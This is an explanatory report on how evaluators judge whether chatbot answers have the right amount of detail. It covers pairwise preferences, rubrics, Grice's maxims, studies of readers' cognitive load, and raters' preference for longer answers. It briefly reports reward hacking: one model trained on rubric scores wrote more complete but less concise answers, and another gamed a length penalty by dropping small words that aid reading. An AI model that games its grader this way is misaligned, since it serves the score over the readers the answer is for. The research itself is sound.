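# How evaluators judge whether a chatbot's answer has the right amount of detail

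## What graders mean by the right amount of detail

Most current chatbots can answer almost any question at almost any length. If a user asks how to boil an egg, a chatbot can write one sentence, or a page on water temperature, altitude and the chemistry of egg white, and both answers may be entirely correct. The people who build and test chatbots therefore have to judge how much detail an answer contains as well as whether it is true.

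The companies' own guidance leaves most of that judgement open. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes a document called the Model Spec on how its models should behave. In the October version, OpenAI (2025) says that answers should be detailed and educational, and that a complete email or working code is better than a fragment. It also says that redundant text wastes readers' time and the money of developers, who generally pay by the token (a word or piece of a word). Apart from technical limits on output, the guidance contains no figure and no rule for weighing detail against brevity. OpenAI revised the document in August 2026, but the main changes described in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) concern other subjects.

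### Three ways of grading an answer

The simplest grade is a single verdict on the whole answer, often a number, given without a list of things to look for. For one of the baselines in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), a language model rated answers on a Likert scale, the kind of rating scale used in surveys, with no written criteria. A middling score of this kind is hard to interpret because the grader could give the same number to an answer that is wordy, thin or partly wrong.

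A pairwise preference avoids the scale. The grader sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Raters often agree with each other more on such choices than on absolute marks, according to *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), because choosing is an easier mental task than scoring. Evaluators can then turn many choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a score *r* and assumes that

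P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means that A wins about 73% of the time. Fitting the model means finding the scores that best account for raters' choices, without considering their reasons, so if raters pick the longer answer more often, longer answers end up with higher scores. A comparison also doesn't measure absolute quality, because one answer wins even when both are bloated. For uses that need an absolute grade, such as feedback to a student, *RealMath-Eval* (2026) points to "pointwise" scoring, in which the grader marks one answer at a time.

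The third way is a rubric, a written set of criteria against which the grader checks the answer. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of the field, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) require that the criteria be in plain words, have a clear relation to each other, can be considered separately, and give the same result when different graders check them. Some rubrics give a graded mark for each of several qualities, such as accuracy or clarity. Others consist of yes-or-no items, each small enough that the grader only has to decide whether the answer meets it, not to what degree. Chen and colleagues place HealthBench, OpenAI's health benchmark, in the yes-or-no group. It uses a set of health conversations and criteria that physicians wrote and weighted by importance (*Rubricon*, 2026).

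Unlike the other two methods, a rubric records why an answer got its mark. But a yes-or-no rubric is an awkward way to judge the amount of detail, which is a matter of degree. It has to split the judgment into separate questions, such as whether the answer mentions a certain symptom or avoids a certain digression. An answer may pass most of them and still be too long or too short.

### Who does the grading

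The most natural grader is the user who asked the question. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors put their own question to two anonymous models and vote for the answer they like better. But many grades come from other people. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) collects 1.3 million pairwise preferences on questions that need an answer of several sentences. These come from Chatbot Arena users, expert and non-expert annotators, and readers of the forums Reddit and Stack Exchange. For the forums, the paper infers preferences from votes, counting a comment as preferred over an earlier one if it had the higher score.

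These graders know different things when they judge detail. A user knows what prompted the question and what they already knew, while a paid rater or forum reader has to imagine the person asking. An expert such as a physician can notice a missing warning when the user would not, but may also find a paragraph easy that a layperson could not understand.

The fourth kind of grader is a model judge, a language model that scores or compares answers. Model judges are popular because they are cheap. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* estimates that human evaluation costs $1,000 or more per thousand items and takes days, while a model judge costs $10 to $50 and takes a few hours. The same overview gives correlations of roughly 0.70 to 0.85 between model judges and human labels. These ranges are approximate, come from earlier studies, and vary a good deal by task. Experts can also write a rubric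 once for a model judge to apply to thousands of answers.

Developers use grades to train models as well as to rank finished ones. In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model write many answers, grades them, and adjusts the model to make the kinds of answer that scored well more likely. The grades may come from a scoring model fitted to human pairwise preferences, as *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) explains, or from a rubric, as in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025). A flawed criterion can therefore teach the model a bad habit. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained a model on rubric scores and found that its answers became more complete but less concise and less relevant.

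### Four things that "too long" can mean

A grader who calls an answer too long may be complaining about any of four quantities. Length is the number of words or tokens. Coverage is the share of the relevant points that the answer contains. Information density is the amount of content in a given length. Reader effort is the work of finding, understanding and using what matters, and it depends on the reader as much as on the text.

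An example in the Model Spec shows how answers can differ in length but not in coverage. A user asks what the capital of France is, and OpenAI approves a six-word sentence that names Paris. It rejects a 35-word reply that begins with France's location, history and cuisine and mentions only in passing, in the last sentence, that Paris is the capital. Both replies contain the one relevant point, so their coverage is the same, but the rejected reply is almost six times as long. Its density isn't low either, because nearly every phrase carries a fact. But the user didn't want the other facts and has to sift through them to find the answer.

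A shorter answer can also take more effort to understand. The prescription "1 tab PO BID PRN" has the same content as "take one tablet by mouth twice a day, when you need it". A pharmacist may well prefer the short version, but it is useless to a patient who does not know the Latin abbreviations.

Evaluators who want to measure these things separately have trouble finding good measures. Jahan and colleagues give separate scores for completeness, relevance, fluency and conciseness, which is better than a single mark. They define conciseness as being succinct yet sufficiently informative, without redundancy, but they compute it from lexical density, which is based on the share of words that carry content (nouns and verbs, say, as against "the" and "of"). An answer that states one fact three times in different nouns could score well on that measure, and so could the rejected reply about France.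 Lexical density doesn't account for what the user needed to know, so it can't show whether the answer was sufficiently informative.

Word count alone is also a weak guide to usefulness. In the experiments of *Flout at Your Own Risk* (2026), one language model wrote messages and another, the "builder", had to act on them. Message length correlated only weakly with a correct result for every combination of models, and the shortest messages were not reliably worse than longer ones. The stronger of two builders appeared less sensitive to the amount of information in a message and more sensitive to what that information was. The readers here were models, so the result does not carry over directly to people, but it clearly shows that a longer message is not necessarily more informative.

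### The maxim of quantity

The classic statement of the problem comes from the philosophy of language. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) treated conversation as a cooperative activity and set out maxims that people expect each other to follow. Two of them concern quantity. A contribution should be "as informative as is required (for the current purposes of the exchange)", and it should not be more informative than that.

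Grice says that if a person mending a car needs four screws, a helper should hand over four, "rather than two or six". The number comes from the car repair. The maxim only ties the right quantity to the purpose of the conversation, which Grice allowed may be indefinite or may change as people talk. A nervous parent and a student with an exam tomorrow may both ask how a vaccine works, but the right amount of detail is different for each. No word limit could follow from the maxim unless somebody first settled who was asking and why.

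Grice was less sure of the second maxim than of the first, since one might argue that excess information only wastes time and doesn't breach cooperation. He answered that it may confuse hearers by raising side issues, and may also mislead them because they assume it was included for a reason. For example, a patient who reads about a rare cancer in an answer about headaches will reasonably suppose that it is there for a reason. Grice also suspected that a separate maxim, to be relevant, might make the second one unnecessary. Evaluators face the same overlap when they have to decide whether a digression counts as excess detail or as irrelevance.

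Grice also distinguished brevity from the amount of information given, though later discussions of chatbot length tend to blur the two. He put his maxim "Be brief" under manner, which concerns how a person says something, and kept quantity for how much information they give. A speaker can breach either without breaching the other. *Are BabyLMs Deaf to Gricean Maxims?* (2025), a test of small language models, has examples that show this. To a question about supper, one reply is "Tomato soup" and the deficient one is "A dish". To a question about pets, one person likes puppies and kittens "which are cute", while the redundant version has "which are pets". In both pairs, the good and bad replies have the same number of words.

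Researchers have tried to make Grice's maxim of quantity usable for grading. In *Not What, But How* (2026), a model judge gives each answer a yes or no for quantity, where yes means adequate information without unnecessary details or omissions. This preserves Grice's idea, but a no doesn't show whether the answer was too thin or too full. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) introduces a benchmark, YapBench, that measures how far the answers of 76 models exceed the shortest answer that is still correct, clear and enough for a typical user. The researchers could measure this because they chose prompts for which brevity is ideal and prepared a baseline answer for each, whereas most health questions don't come with a fixed purpose and a baseline answer.

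### An invented example: the nosebleed

The following question, the two answers and the list of points are invented. A user writes, "My nose is bleeding. What should I do?" The short answer has 37 words:

> Sit down and lean forward. Pinch the soft part of your nose for 10 to 15 minutes without letting go, breathing through your mouth. If it is still bleeding after that, get medical help.

The long answer has 142:

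> Nosebleeds, which doctors call epistaxis, are very common. Most begin in Kiesselbach's plexus, a network of small blood vessels at the front of the nose, and doctors divide them into anterior and posterior types. If your nose is bleeding, sit down and lean forward, not back, so that blood doesn't run down your throat. Pinch the soft part of your nose for 10 to 15 minutes without letting go, and breathe through your mouth. Humidifiers, which come in cool-mist and warm-mist models, add moisture to dry indoor air. Get medical help if the bleeding has not stopped after 15 minutes, or at once if the nosebleed followed a blow to the head. Do not pick or blow your nose for the next day. Specialists can seal a vessel that keeps bleeding with heat or a chemical called silver nitrate.

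Suppose that a physician has listed nine relevant points, and that a point counts only if the answer states it outright.

| Relevant point | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sit down and lean forward | yes | yes |
| 2. Pinch the soft part of the nose | yes | yes |
| 3. Keep pinching for 10 to 15 minutes | yes | yes |
| 4. Breathe through the mouth | yes | yes |
| 5. Get medical help if the bleeding continues | yes | yes |
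| 6. Get help at once after a blow to the head | no | yes |
| 7. Do not tilt the head back | no | yes |
| 8. Do not pick or blow the nose for a day | no | yes |
| 9. Seek advice if you take blood-thinning medicine | no | no |

The short answer covers five of the nine points and the long one covers eight. The short answer uses about 7 words per relevant point and the long one about 18, largely because 62 of the long answer's 142 words are about medical names, humidifiers and a specialist procedure. The long answer also takes more effort than its length suggests, since the first instruction comes after 34 words that don't help someone with a nosebleed.

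Which answer is better depends on the reader. The short one is probably enough for someone whose nose started bleeding over breakfast, and point 7 is hardly necessary if they are already leaning forward. For someone who has just been hit in the face by a cricket ball, point 6 matters most, and only the long answer includes it.

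## What too much or too little detail does to readers

Working memory, which holds information while a person uses it, can keep only a few new things at once. Cognitive load theory, which goes back to John Sweller's work in the 1980s, starts from this limit. Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026) explain in *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* that the load depends on how many pieces of information there are and how many of them the reader has to consider together. A list of ten foods rich in iron is easy to follow because the reader can consider each item separately. A dose that depends on the patient's weight, kidney function and other medicines is harder to follow, even in fewer words, because each fact changes what the others mean.

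The theory distinguishes inherent difficulty, which belongs to the subject, from avoidable difficulty, which comes from the presentation. The dose is inherently difficult, however it is written. Most of the difficulty in the long answer about nosebleeds was avoidable, because the reader had to read about Kiesselbach's plexus before learning that they should sit down. Cutting a step can also add avoidable difficulty if the reader then has to work it out. How much explanation is avoidable depends partly on what the reader already knows.

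Researchers who study information overload often describe the relationship between information and decision quality as an inverted U. As people get more information, their decisions improve up to a peak, then get worse because they can't process it all. The initial improvement is hardly in doubt, since someone with no information can only guess. It would help a grader to know where the peak lies and how steeply quality falls after it, but neither can be determined from the general shape of the curve.

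The evidence that too much detail in chatbot answers hurts readers is thin. *Beyond Factual Accuracy* (2026) cites earlier research that excess information, even when correct, raises cognitive load and makes decisions less efficient, but only as background to a benchmark that doesn't measure cognitive load. Wang and colleagues suggest that more detail may help only up to a point, citing a 24-participant experiment in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

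The curve also assumes that people try to take in everything they are given, and chatbot users often don't. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) used webcams to track where 59 paid online workers looked while reading chatbot answers. On average, they gave the most attention to the early part of an answer. They reached the end of short answers quickly and went back over what they had read, but with longer answers they spent more of their time on the early part, and some barely read the answer at all. Webcam tracking is imprecise, but the pattern matters for grading because a rubric would give credit for a detail whether or not the reader got to it. In the long nosebleed answer, for example, the warning about a blow to the head comes about 100 words in.

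### Repeated questions in 84,000 conversations

In the largest study of the problem, Wang and colleagues looked for places where a conversation visibly went wrong. They analysed more than 84,000 ChatGPT and Gemini conversations from July to October 2025, about 43,100 on finance and 41,500 on health. US users had agreed to share them for payment.

The researchers counted two signs of difficulty. The first was repeated prompting, in which a user asks substantially the same thing again. A program compared the words of each prompt with those of every earlier prompt in the conversation, and flagged it if the similarity reached 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1. The second was a request for clarification after a misunderstanding, such as "I don't get your answer". A language model trained on hand-labelled examples identified these requests, and the analysis excluded questions about the subject itself,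 such as "what does this term mean". Neither sign measures cognitive load directly, and the counts miss users who give up and close the window or who misunderstand the answer without noticing.

For the chatbot's answers before the first sign of trouble, Wang and colleagues calculated five measures:

- length in words
- reading ease, by the Flesch formula, which uses the length of sentences and the number of syllables in words
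- formatting, meaning the number of list items, headings, bold phrases and similar elements per 30 words
- lexical diversity, which is higher when a text goes on longer without repeating its vocabulary
- information density, the ratio of content words to function words, which has the same weakness as the lexical density described earlier

They then estimated how each measure related to the two signs of difficulty, adjusting for the topic, the user's goal, the length and reading ease of the user's prompts, and the choice of chatbot. The results are odds ratios, where 1 means no association and 1.10 means 10% higher odds of difficulty for each extra unit of the measure.

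| Feature of the answers | Repeated prompting, finance | Repeated prompting, health | Clarification, finance | Clarification, health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length (per word) | 0.997 | 0.997 | not significant | 1.00 after rounding |
| Reading ease | not significant | not significant | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Formatting | 1.10 | 1.12 | not significant | 0.78 |
| Lexical diversity | 0.99 | 0.99 | not significant | not significant |
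| Information density | not significant | not significant | not significant | not significant |

Longer answers were associated with less repeated prompting, whereas a simple overload theory predicts more. The odds ratio was 0.997 per additional word, which compounds to about a quarter lower odds over 100 words. In health, formatting was associated with more repeated prompting but fewer requests for clarification. Text that scored as easier to read was associated with slightly more requests for clarification.

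Wang and colleagues conclude that length has no fixed effect because it interacts with other features of an answer. In shorter answers, a more varied vocabulary was associated with substantially less repeated prompting. This advantage shrank as answers grew longer, and in the finance conversations it disappeared at around 600 words and then reversed slightly. The health conversations showed the same kind of interaction. The researchers warn against treating 600 words as a general threshold, because it comes from one fitted model.

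Length also interacted with information density, but only in finance and only for clarification requests. Longer answers went with fewer requests when density was low and more when it was high, and the two lines crossed at 150 to 200 words. A plausible explanation is that extra words help when they explain an idea already in the answer and hurt when they add more ideas. Wang and colleagues call this a "conversational complexity budget", meaning that readers can handle one kind of difficulty if the others are modest. They did not measure any such capacity, so they present the budget as a way of thinking about the results.

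The user's goal had some of the largest associations with repeated prompting and requests for clarification. In finance, the odds of repeated prompting were about twice as high when people were doing complex research (odds ratio 2.13) and lower when they were looking up a simple fact (0.81). The odds of a request for clarification were 2.57 times as high when people were trying to learn about finance, presumably because they were asking about things they didn't already understand.

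These findings are observational. Nobody assigned users to long or short answers, so the questions that drew long answers may have differed in other ways from those that drew short ones. The comparison between chatbots shows the limits of adjusting for such differences. Gemini conversations had about four times the odds of repeated prompting even after every adjustment, but users had chosen their own chatbot, and Wang and colleagues decline to treat the gap as a difference in quality.

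The favourable result for long answers has at least two other possible explanations. First, long answers may end conversations sooner, for good or bad reasons, and a user who writes only one prompt can't repeat it. The adjustments don't include the number of prompts in a conversation. Second, long answers take longer to arrive, so some of the people who didn't ask again may have lost patience. In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied 324,029 conversations on compar:IA, the French government's site for comparing chatbots. Using delays caused by congestion rather than by the answer itself, they found that each doubling of the wait in the first exchange lowered the chance of a second question by 1.3 percentage points.

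### Students who were still confused

Long answers did worse in a study of students who had already expressed confusion. In *Micro-Level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions*, Sharmin, Abrar and colleagues (2026) used records from an undergraduate artificial intelligence course where students could ask a chatbot tutor for programming help. They found 1,718 cases where a student showed continuing confusion, received an answer and wrote again, and they related the length of each answer to the student's next message. A language model labelled the exchanges, and its labels for confusion agreed closely with those of two human coders on a sample of 150.

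For each extra 100 words in the tutor's answer, the odds that the student showed understanding in the next message were about 20% lower (odds ratio 0.80, 95% confidence interval 0.72 to 0.89), and the odds of renewed confusion were about 10% higher (1.10, 1.03 to 1.19). Starting from the overall rates, these changes in odds correspond to a drop from 11.7% to about 9.6% for understanding and a rise from 25.8% to about 27.7% for renewed confusion. In the quarter of cases with the shortest answers, 16.2% of students showed understanding, compared with 6.1% in the quarter with the longest.

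Harder questions could explain both results. Suppose one student has left out a bracket and another has a neural network that runs without errors but gives the same prediction for every image. The second student will probably get a longer answer, because there are more possible causes, and will probably still be stuck afterwards. Across many such students, long answers would be followed by confusion even if the length did no harm. Sharmin and colleagues acknowledge this. Their analysis accounts for repeated messages from the same student and for whether an answer contained examples or encouragement, but it doesn't measure how hard the problem was.

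The labels also make the result harder to interpret. "Understanding" includes moving on to a new topic without further signs of confusion, which a student might also do after giving up. Students who come back with the same error count as confused, even if they understood the answer and the suggested fix didn't work.

The kind of detail may matter as well as the amount. Answers with an analogy, a comparison or an example had about twice the odds of being followed by a message that showed understanding (odds ratio 2.08, interval 1.23 to 3.51), after allowing for length. Only 90 of the 1,718 answers had one, and the tutor may have used them more often for problems that were easy to illustrate. Still, a rule that shortened every answer might remove the part that helps.

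The two observational studies both count a repeated question as a sign of trouble, but Wang and colleagues found fewer repeats after longer answers, while Sharmin and colleagues found more. Length may affect the two groups differently, since a student who is already confused has less attention to spare than someone asking an ordinary question about a pension. The two sets of questions may also differ in ways that neither analysis captures. Only an experiment that gives people short and long answers to the same question could separate these explanations.

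### Catching a chatbot's mistakes

Friedman and colleagues showed 24 participants 15 questions adapted from the Watson–Glaser test of critical thinking, which asks, for example, whether a statement depends on a certain assumption. Each question came with an explanation and a yes-or-no conclusion from ChatGPT. The conclusion was right in eight cases. In the other seven, the researchers had introduced an error into the conclusion without changing the reasoning. Participants had to say whether the chatbot's response was correct.

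The explanations ran from 42 to 150 words. The researchers afterwards sorted them into three groups by length and estimated the chance that a participant would judge each kind of response correctly. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| ChatGPT's conclusion | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 25% (13–42) | 54% (36–71) | 31% (17–49) |
| Right | 72% (53–85) | 81% (72–88) | 80% (54–93) |

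The length of the explanation made little difference when the chatbot was right. When it was wrong, people caught the error about twice as often with a medium explanation as with a short one, and long explanations were little better than short ones. Friedman and colleagues had predicted this inverted U. They suggest that a medium explanation gives people enough structure to engage with the reasoning without overwhelming them.

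But the peak is based on only seven wrong responses across three groups, or two or three per group on average, so a single obvious mistake among the medium ones could produce much of the difference. The statistical model allows for some questions being harder than others, but it can't fully separate the effect of an explanation's length from the effect of its question, because each question had only one explanation. The intervals for short and medium explanations also overlap. And 54% is close to chance, so even the medium explanations didn't make people good at spotting errors.

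The experiment is also limited by the range of lengths it tested. Its "long" explanations had at most 150 words, while the tutor's answers to confused students averaged 442. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a very short explanation makes errors hard to catch than that a typical chatbot answer is too long. The researchers also point out that it can't show whether the extra information or the extra reading time made the difference.

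In *ReLay* (2026), 50 people answered comprehension questions after reading plain-language summaries. They did better in a session with AI-written summaries, which averaged 285 words, than with longer ones by human writers. But length may not explain the difference, because participants could also converse with the chatbot in the AI session, and everyone had completed the session with the human-written summaries first. *HARP* (2026) describes a study that would test the effect of length more directly. Each participant would get short, medium or long answers, in technical or plain language, about the same document, and would then take a test of recall and comprehension. Data collection had not begun when the paper appeared in July.

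### When a short message is enough

A short message works when the reader can supply what it leaves out. Linguists have a formal version of this idea called the Rational Speech Act framework, which Das, Demberg and Feit (2026), in *Must AI Spell It Out?*, tested on people. In the framework, a listener who hears a message *u* combines what a speaker would be likely to say with what the listener already believes, and so arrives at a probability L(*p* | *u*) for each possible meaning *p*. The speaker then chooses the message with the highest value of

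log L(*p* | *u*) − C(*u*),

where C is the cost of the message, such as the time it takes to say.

How much detail a reader needs depends on what the reader already expects, as a hypothetical example shows. An operator is watching four drones, and the battery of drone 3 is failing. The assistant can say "battery low", which carries no penalty, or "drone 3, battery low", which carries a penalty of 0.5. Each message's score is the log of the probability the operator assigns to the right drone, minus the penalty. The full message leaves no doubt, so it scores −0.5. An operator who expects trouble from drone 3 is 95% sure that "battery low" refers to it, so the short message scores log 0.95, or about −0.05, and is better. An operator with no such expectation can only guess among the four, so the short message scores log 0.25, or about −1.39, and the full message is better.

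Das and colleagues gave 114 people a task like this, with spoken alerts. One assistant announced every problem in full, in the order they arose. The other used a model of what the listener knew to decide what to leave out. Participants understood the shortened alerts almost as reliably as full ones and acted on them sooner. They also detected more problems overall and didn't report greater mental demand. The second assistant also chose which problems to mention and when, so brevity alone doesn't explain the extra detections. It also had an advantage that chatbots usually lack, because the researchers had briefed the participants and knew what they had been told.

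### Short text that is hard to read

A writer can also save words by packing the same information more tightly. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) study constructions that earlier research has linked to slower or more difficult reading. Some of them appear below, with examples from the paper and plainer versions added for this report.

| Construction | Example | Plainer version |
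|---|---|---|
| Object relative clause without "that" | the house the contractors built | the house that the contractors built |
| Noun used as a verb | calendar it | put it in the calendar |
| Several nouns in a row | horror movie soundtrack generator | a program that makes soundtracks for horror films |
| Lifeless subject with a verb meant for living things | this asymmetry bites | this asymmetry causes problems |

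They also measured dependency length, the distance between grammatically linked words, such as a subject and its verb. Readers have to remember the first word until they reach the second. Another measure was how often a text used pairs of neighbouring words that never occur in a large collection of human writing, because unexpected words take longer to read.

The researchers collected 120 casual conversations, 45 programming sessions and 980 essays from 14 models. Nine of the models were at or near the frontier, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K2.5, and five were small open models. For comparable human writing, they used film and television subtitles for conversation, the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange for programming, and 2,934 high-scoring essays by American school students.

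All nine of the larger models used more rare word combinations than human writers did, and more inanimate subjects with verbs that normally describe living things. Most also had longer dependencies, more stacked nouns and more clauses without "that" in conversation. The human texts are an imperfect comparison, though. Subtitles are written for actors to speak, and both of the results that hold for all nine models come from essays by students in grades 6 to 12, so it isn't surprising that Claude used rarer word combinations than they did.

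A second comparison avoids this problem. Clark and colleagues used machine translation to turn each sentence into Japanese and back, producing a paraphrase with roughly the same meaning. If a construction became rarer in the paraphrase, the model could have said much the same thing in a more ordinary way. In all three settings, rare word combinations were more common in the originals than in the paraphrases for almost all the larger models, and clauses without "that" largely followed the same pattern. Some change was expected because machine translation tends to make any text more conventional, but the small Llama models' text changed little or not at all. In the Olmo family of open models, the effect was larger in the version trained to follow instructions than in the basic model, and larger still in the version trained to reason. The trend can also reverse, as when Claude Opus 5.5 scored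 lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons of these difficult features.

Clark and colleagues suspect that the cause is training on mathematics, programming and other tasks with checkable answers. Such training rewards a model for being right, whether or not a person can follow the text, and limits on how much text a model can handle favour compression. To test part of this idea, they trained a small model to turn event descriptions into English sentences. The model earned a reward for a correct sentence, minus a penalty λ for each token. A second setting, β, held the model close to its original way of writing. If two correct versions of a sentence differ by Δ tokens, the best strategy under these rules raises the log odds of the shorter one by

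λΔ / β.

With the highest penalty used (λ = 0.1), a one-token saving and β = 0.04, this comes to 2.5. A model that originally chose evenly between "knew the answer was wrong" and "knew that the answer was wrong" should then choose the shorter version about 92% of the time.

In the experiment, the preference for shorter versions rose with the penalty. When nothing held the model to its original style, it left out "that" more than 98% of the time in the constructions it was trained on, at every level of penalty. Human writers vary, and tend to keep the word when what follows is hard to predict. The model also dropped the word more often in similar phrases that were not in the training, such as "so (that)" and "sure (that)". Of four unrelated constructions, only one shifted, and only when nothing held the model to its original style.

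The experiment shows that a length penalty can produce this kind of writing, but not that one did so in Claude or GPT. Evaluators who take off points for each word to discourage long answers risk the same result, because a model can lower its word count by dropping the small words that help people read while keeping every digression.

Clark and colleagues did not time anyone reading the texts or ask anyone questions about them. The claim that the texts are hard to understand rests on earlier experiments with the same constructions. Those experiments give good reason to expect some difficulty, but they don't show how much there is in a whole chatbot answer, where context may make an odd phrase clear.

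Cekini, Biondi and colleagues (2026) come closer to an estimate in *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing*, although their reading times are predictions too. They trained a model on recordings of people's eye movements and applied it to 496 human-written articles and to rewrites by a language model instructed to keep the information the same. The predicted time per word was higher for the rewrites, which tended to use longer, less common words that typically take longer to read. But the rewrites were also shorter, and their predicted total time was slightly lower. By this estimate, the rewrites take no longer to read overall, but the eye-movement model predicts only how long readers' eyes stay on each word, not whether they understand it.

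## What human raters prefer and where they disagree

When people compare two chatbot answers to the same question, the longer one tends to win. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) gives figures from a chat application where people use models for their own purposes. The application occasionally shows them two answers side by side, without naming the models, and they can choose one or rate both good or both bad. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. That gap is extreme, at roughly 1,500 English words, but the longer answer's win rate rose as the gap grew.

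Longer answers also tend to have more headings and bullet points, so some of their appeal may lie in the formatting. LMArena, which runs Chatbot Arena, separates the two by adding terms for style to the Bradley–Terry model. With length as the only style feature, the model becomes

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B + γz)),

where *r* is now the strength of the model that wrote each answer, *z* is the difference between the two lengths divided by their sum, and γ is the effect of length on votes. Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative. Twenty extra tokens give *z* = 0.33 when the answers have 40 and 20 tokens, but only 0.02 when they have 520 and 500.

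*Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, 2024) introduced this method and found that length mattered far more than formatting. A 2025 update, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, gives a coefficient of 0.24 for length and no more than 0.03 for headings, lists or bold text. When LMArena (2025) released 140,000 newer votes that July, it described the style coefficients as fairly stable over time. Scale AI's rankings fit the same pattern. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first both before any adjustment and after an adjustment for formatting, but dropped to fourth after an adjustment for length.

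### Longer or better?

Longer answers might win because they are better. For example, Li and colleagues note that step-by-step reasoning makes an answer longer and may also make it more accurate. Their method adjusts for each model's overall strength but not for the quality of individual answers.

In a personal analysis of 140,000 LMArena votes, Liu (2026) tried to predict the winning answer from 11 features of the text, such as word count and number of headings, with no information about its meaning. When one winning and one losing answer were picked at random, the features identified the winner about 66% of the time, and word count was the strongest predictor. In contests between models with similar overall win rates, however, the coefficient for word count fell from 0.58 to 0.14, and paragraphs and bullet points became more important.

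Much of the apparent preference for length may therefore come from stronger models writing longer answers. But Liu's comparison could understate the real effect of length. A model's win rate includes any votes it gained by being wordy, so if a wordy model and a terse one have equal win rates, the wordy one is probably weaker in other respects.

Comparing two answers from the same model is a better way to hold quality steady. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) does this with PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people rated answers from 1 to 100. At the start of each conversation, up to four models answered the same prompt. An answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher, after adjusting for the model and for features such as relevance and formatting, while the same increase in lists and headings added 1.9 points. Later in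 the conversation, people rated two answers from a single model. They still preferred longer answers, but the effect was much smaller, at 1.8 points. The first answers also had a median of only 57 words, so many people may have had good reason to want more.

Unlike these studies, *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) deliberately varied the length of answers, with practising attorneys as the raters. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write legal documents at three intended levels of quality, and the attorneys usually preferred the better version, but it was also longer in 99.3% of comparisons. The researchers therefore generated new versions of the weaker documents that were longer than the better ones by about as much as the originals had been shorter. If the excellent document had 1,400 words and the weaker one 1,000, the new version of the weaker one had about 1,800.

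Twelve attorneys then repeated 300 of their comparisons with the new rivals. The share who preferred the excellent document fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. To divide this result between length and everything else, Yang and colleagues assume that reversing the gap reverses the effect of length, *L*, and leaves the remaining advantage, *Q*, unchanged:

before = 50 + Q + L = 70.3

after = 50 + Q − L = 43.7

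Solving the two equations gives *L* = 13.3 percentage points and *Q* = 7.0, so about two-thirds of the original advantage was associated with length. The estimate is imprecise (the 95% confidence interval for *L* runs from 5.7 to 20.5). It also doesn't show that the attorneys were biased, because an extra 800 words of legal analysis may contain something useful, and asking a model for a longer document can change more than its length. The experiment does show that whatever makes long answers attractive also affects people with years of training in a field.

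### Why a rater may choose the longer answer

A long answer can look like it took more work. Scale AI found that people also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. It suggests that they may associate the wait with a more thorough answer, although other differences between the models could explain the pattern.

A longer answer is also more likely to contain the point someone wants. Suppose a person with a nosebleed needs exactly one of the nine points in the earlier example, and a rater has no idea which. The short answer has a 5 in 9 (56%) chance of containing it, and the long answer has an 8 in 9 (89%) chance. The rater therefore has good reason to choose the long answer, but the person with the nosebleed has to search it for the one point they need.

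The third reason is that checking claims takes time. A rater who doesn't check each one has to judge by appearances, and length is easy to see. In the PRISM data, Chen and colleagues found that people rated their chosen answer as more factual and informative when it was longer than the alternatives. These ratings had almost no association with the density of numbers and names, a rough measure of how many specific facts a text contains for its length. The association with answer length was also weak, and longer answers may have contained more facts.

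Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how the length of an explanation affects people's confidence in an answer. In one experiment, 179 people each saw a language model's answers to 40 academic or trivia questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Each answer came with a long explanation (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), a short one (24 to 34 words), or only a statement of how sure the model was. The researchers also varied whether the model sounded unsure, somewhat sure or sure. Different people saw different versions of each question, so differences between questions can't easily explain the results.

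People were more confident in an answer with a short explanation than in one with none, and more confident still when the explanation was long. The longer explanations raised their trust in right and wrong answers alike. To test whether this confidence was justified, Steyvers and colleagues calculated how often people would rate a randomly chosen right answer as more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one, where guessing would give 0.5 and perfect judgement 1. The average was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, a difference small enough to be chance.

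Friedman and colleagues found that people caught more errors with medium-length explanations than with short ones, but in their study an attentive reader could notice that a wrong conclusion didn't fit the reasoning. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, the model's explanations supported whichever answer it had given. Most participants knew little about the academic subjects, so a longer explanation of a wrong answer gave them few ways to catch the mistake.

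### Valuing an answer without reading it all

People can also appreciate detail that they only skim. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews that Google researchers held with people as they asked chatbots about their own health, including headaches, blood pressure and osteoporosis. In one round, 11 participants each had an hour-long session in which they tried an ordinary version of Gemini 2.5 Flash and a version that the researchers had trained to ask about the user's situation.

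Participants more often reported scanning the longer answers for relevant information, while people in an earlier round, who used different chatbots, more often read whole answers. Yet when interviewers asked about length, participants tended to say they valued the longer, more comprehensive answers. One liked an answer because "it looks like it's trying more", which fits the idea that people see length as a sign of effort.

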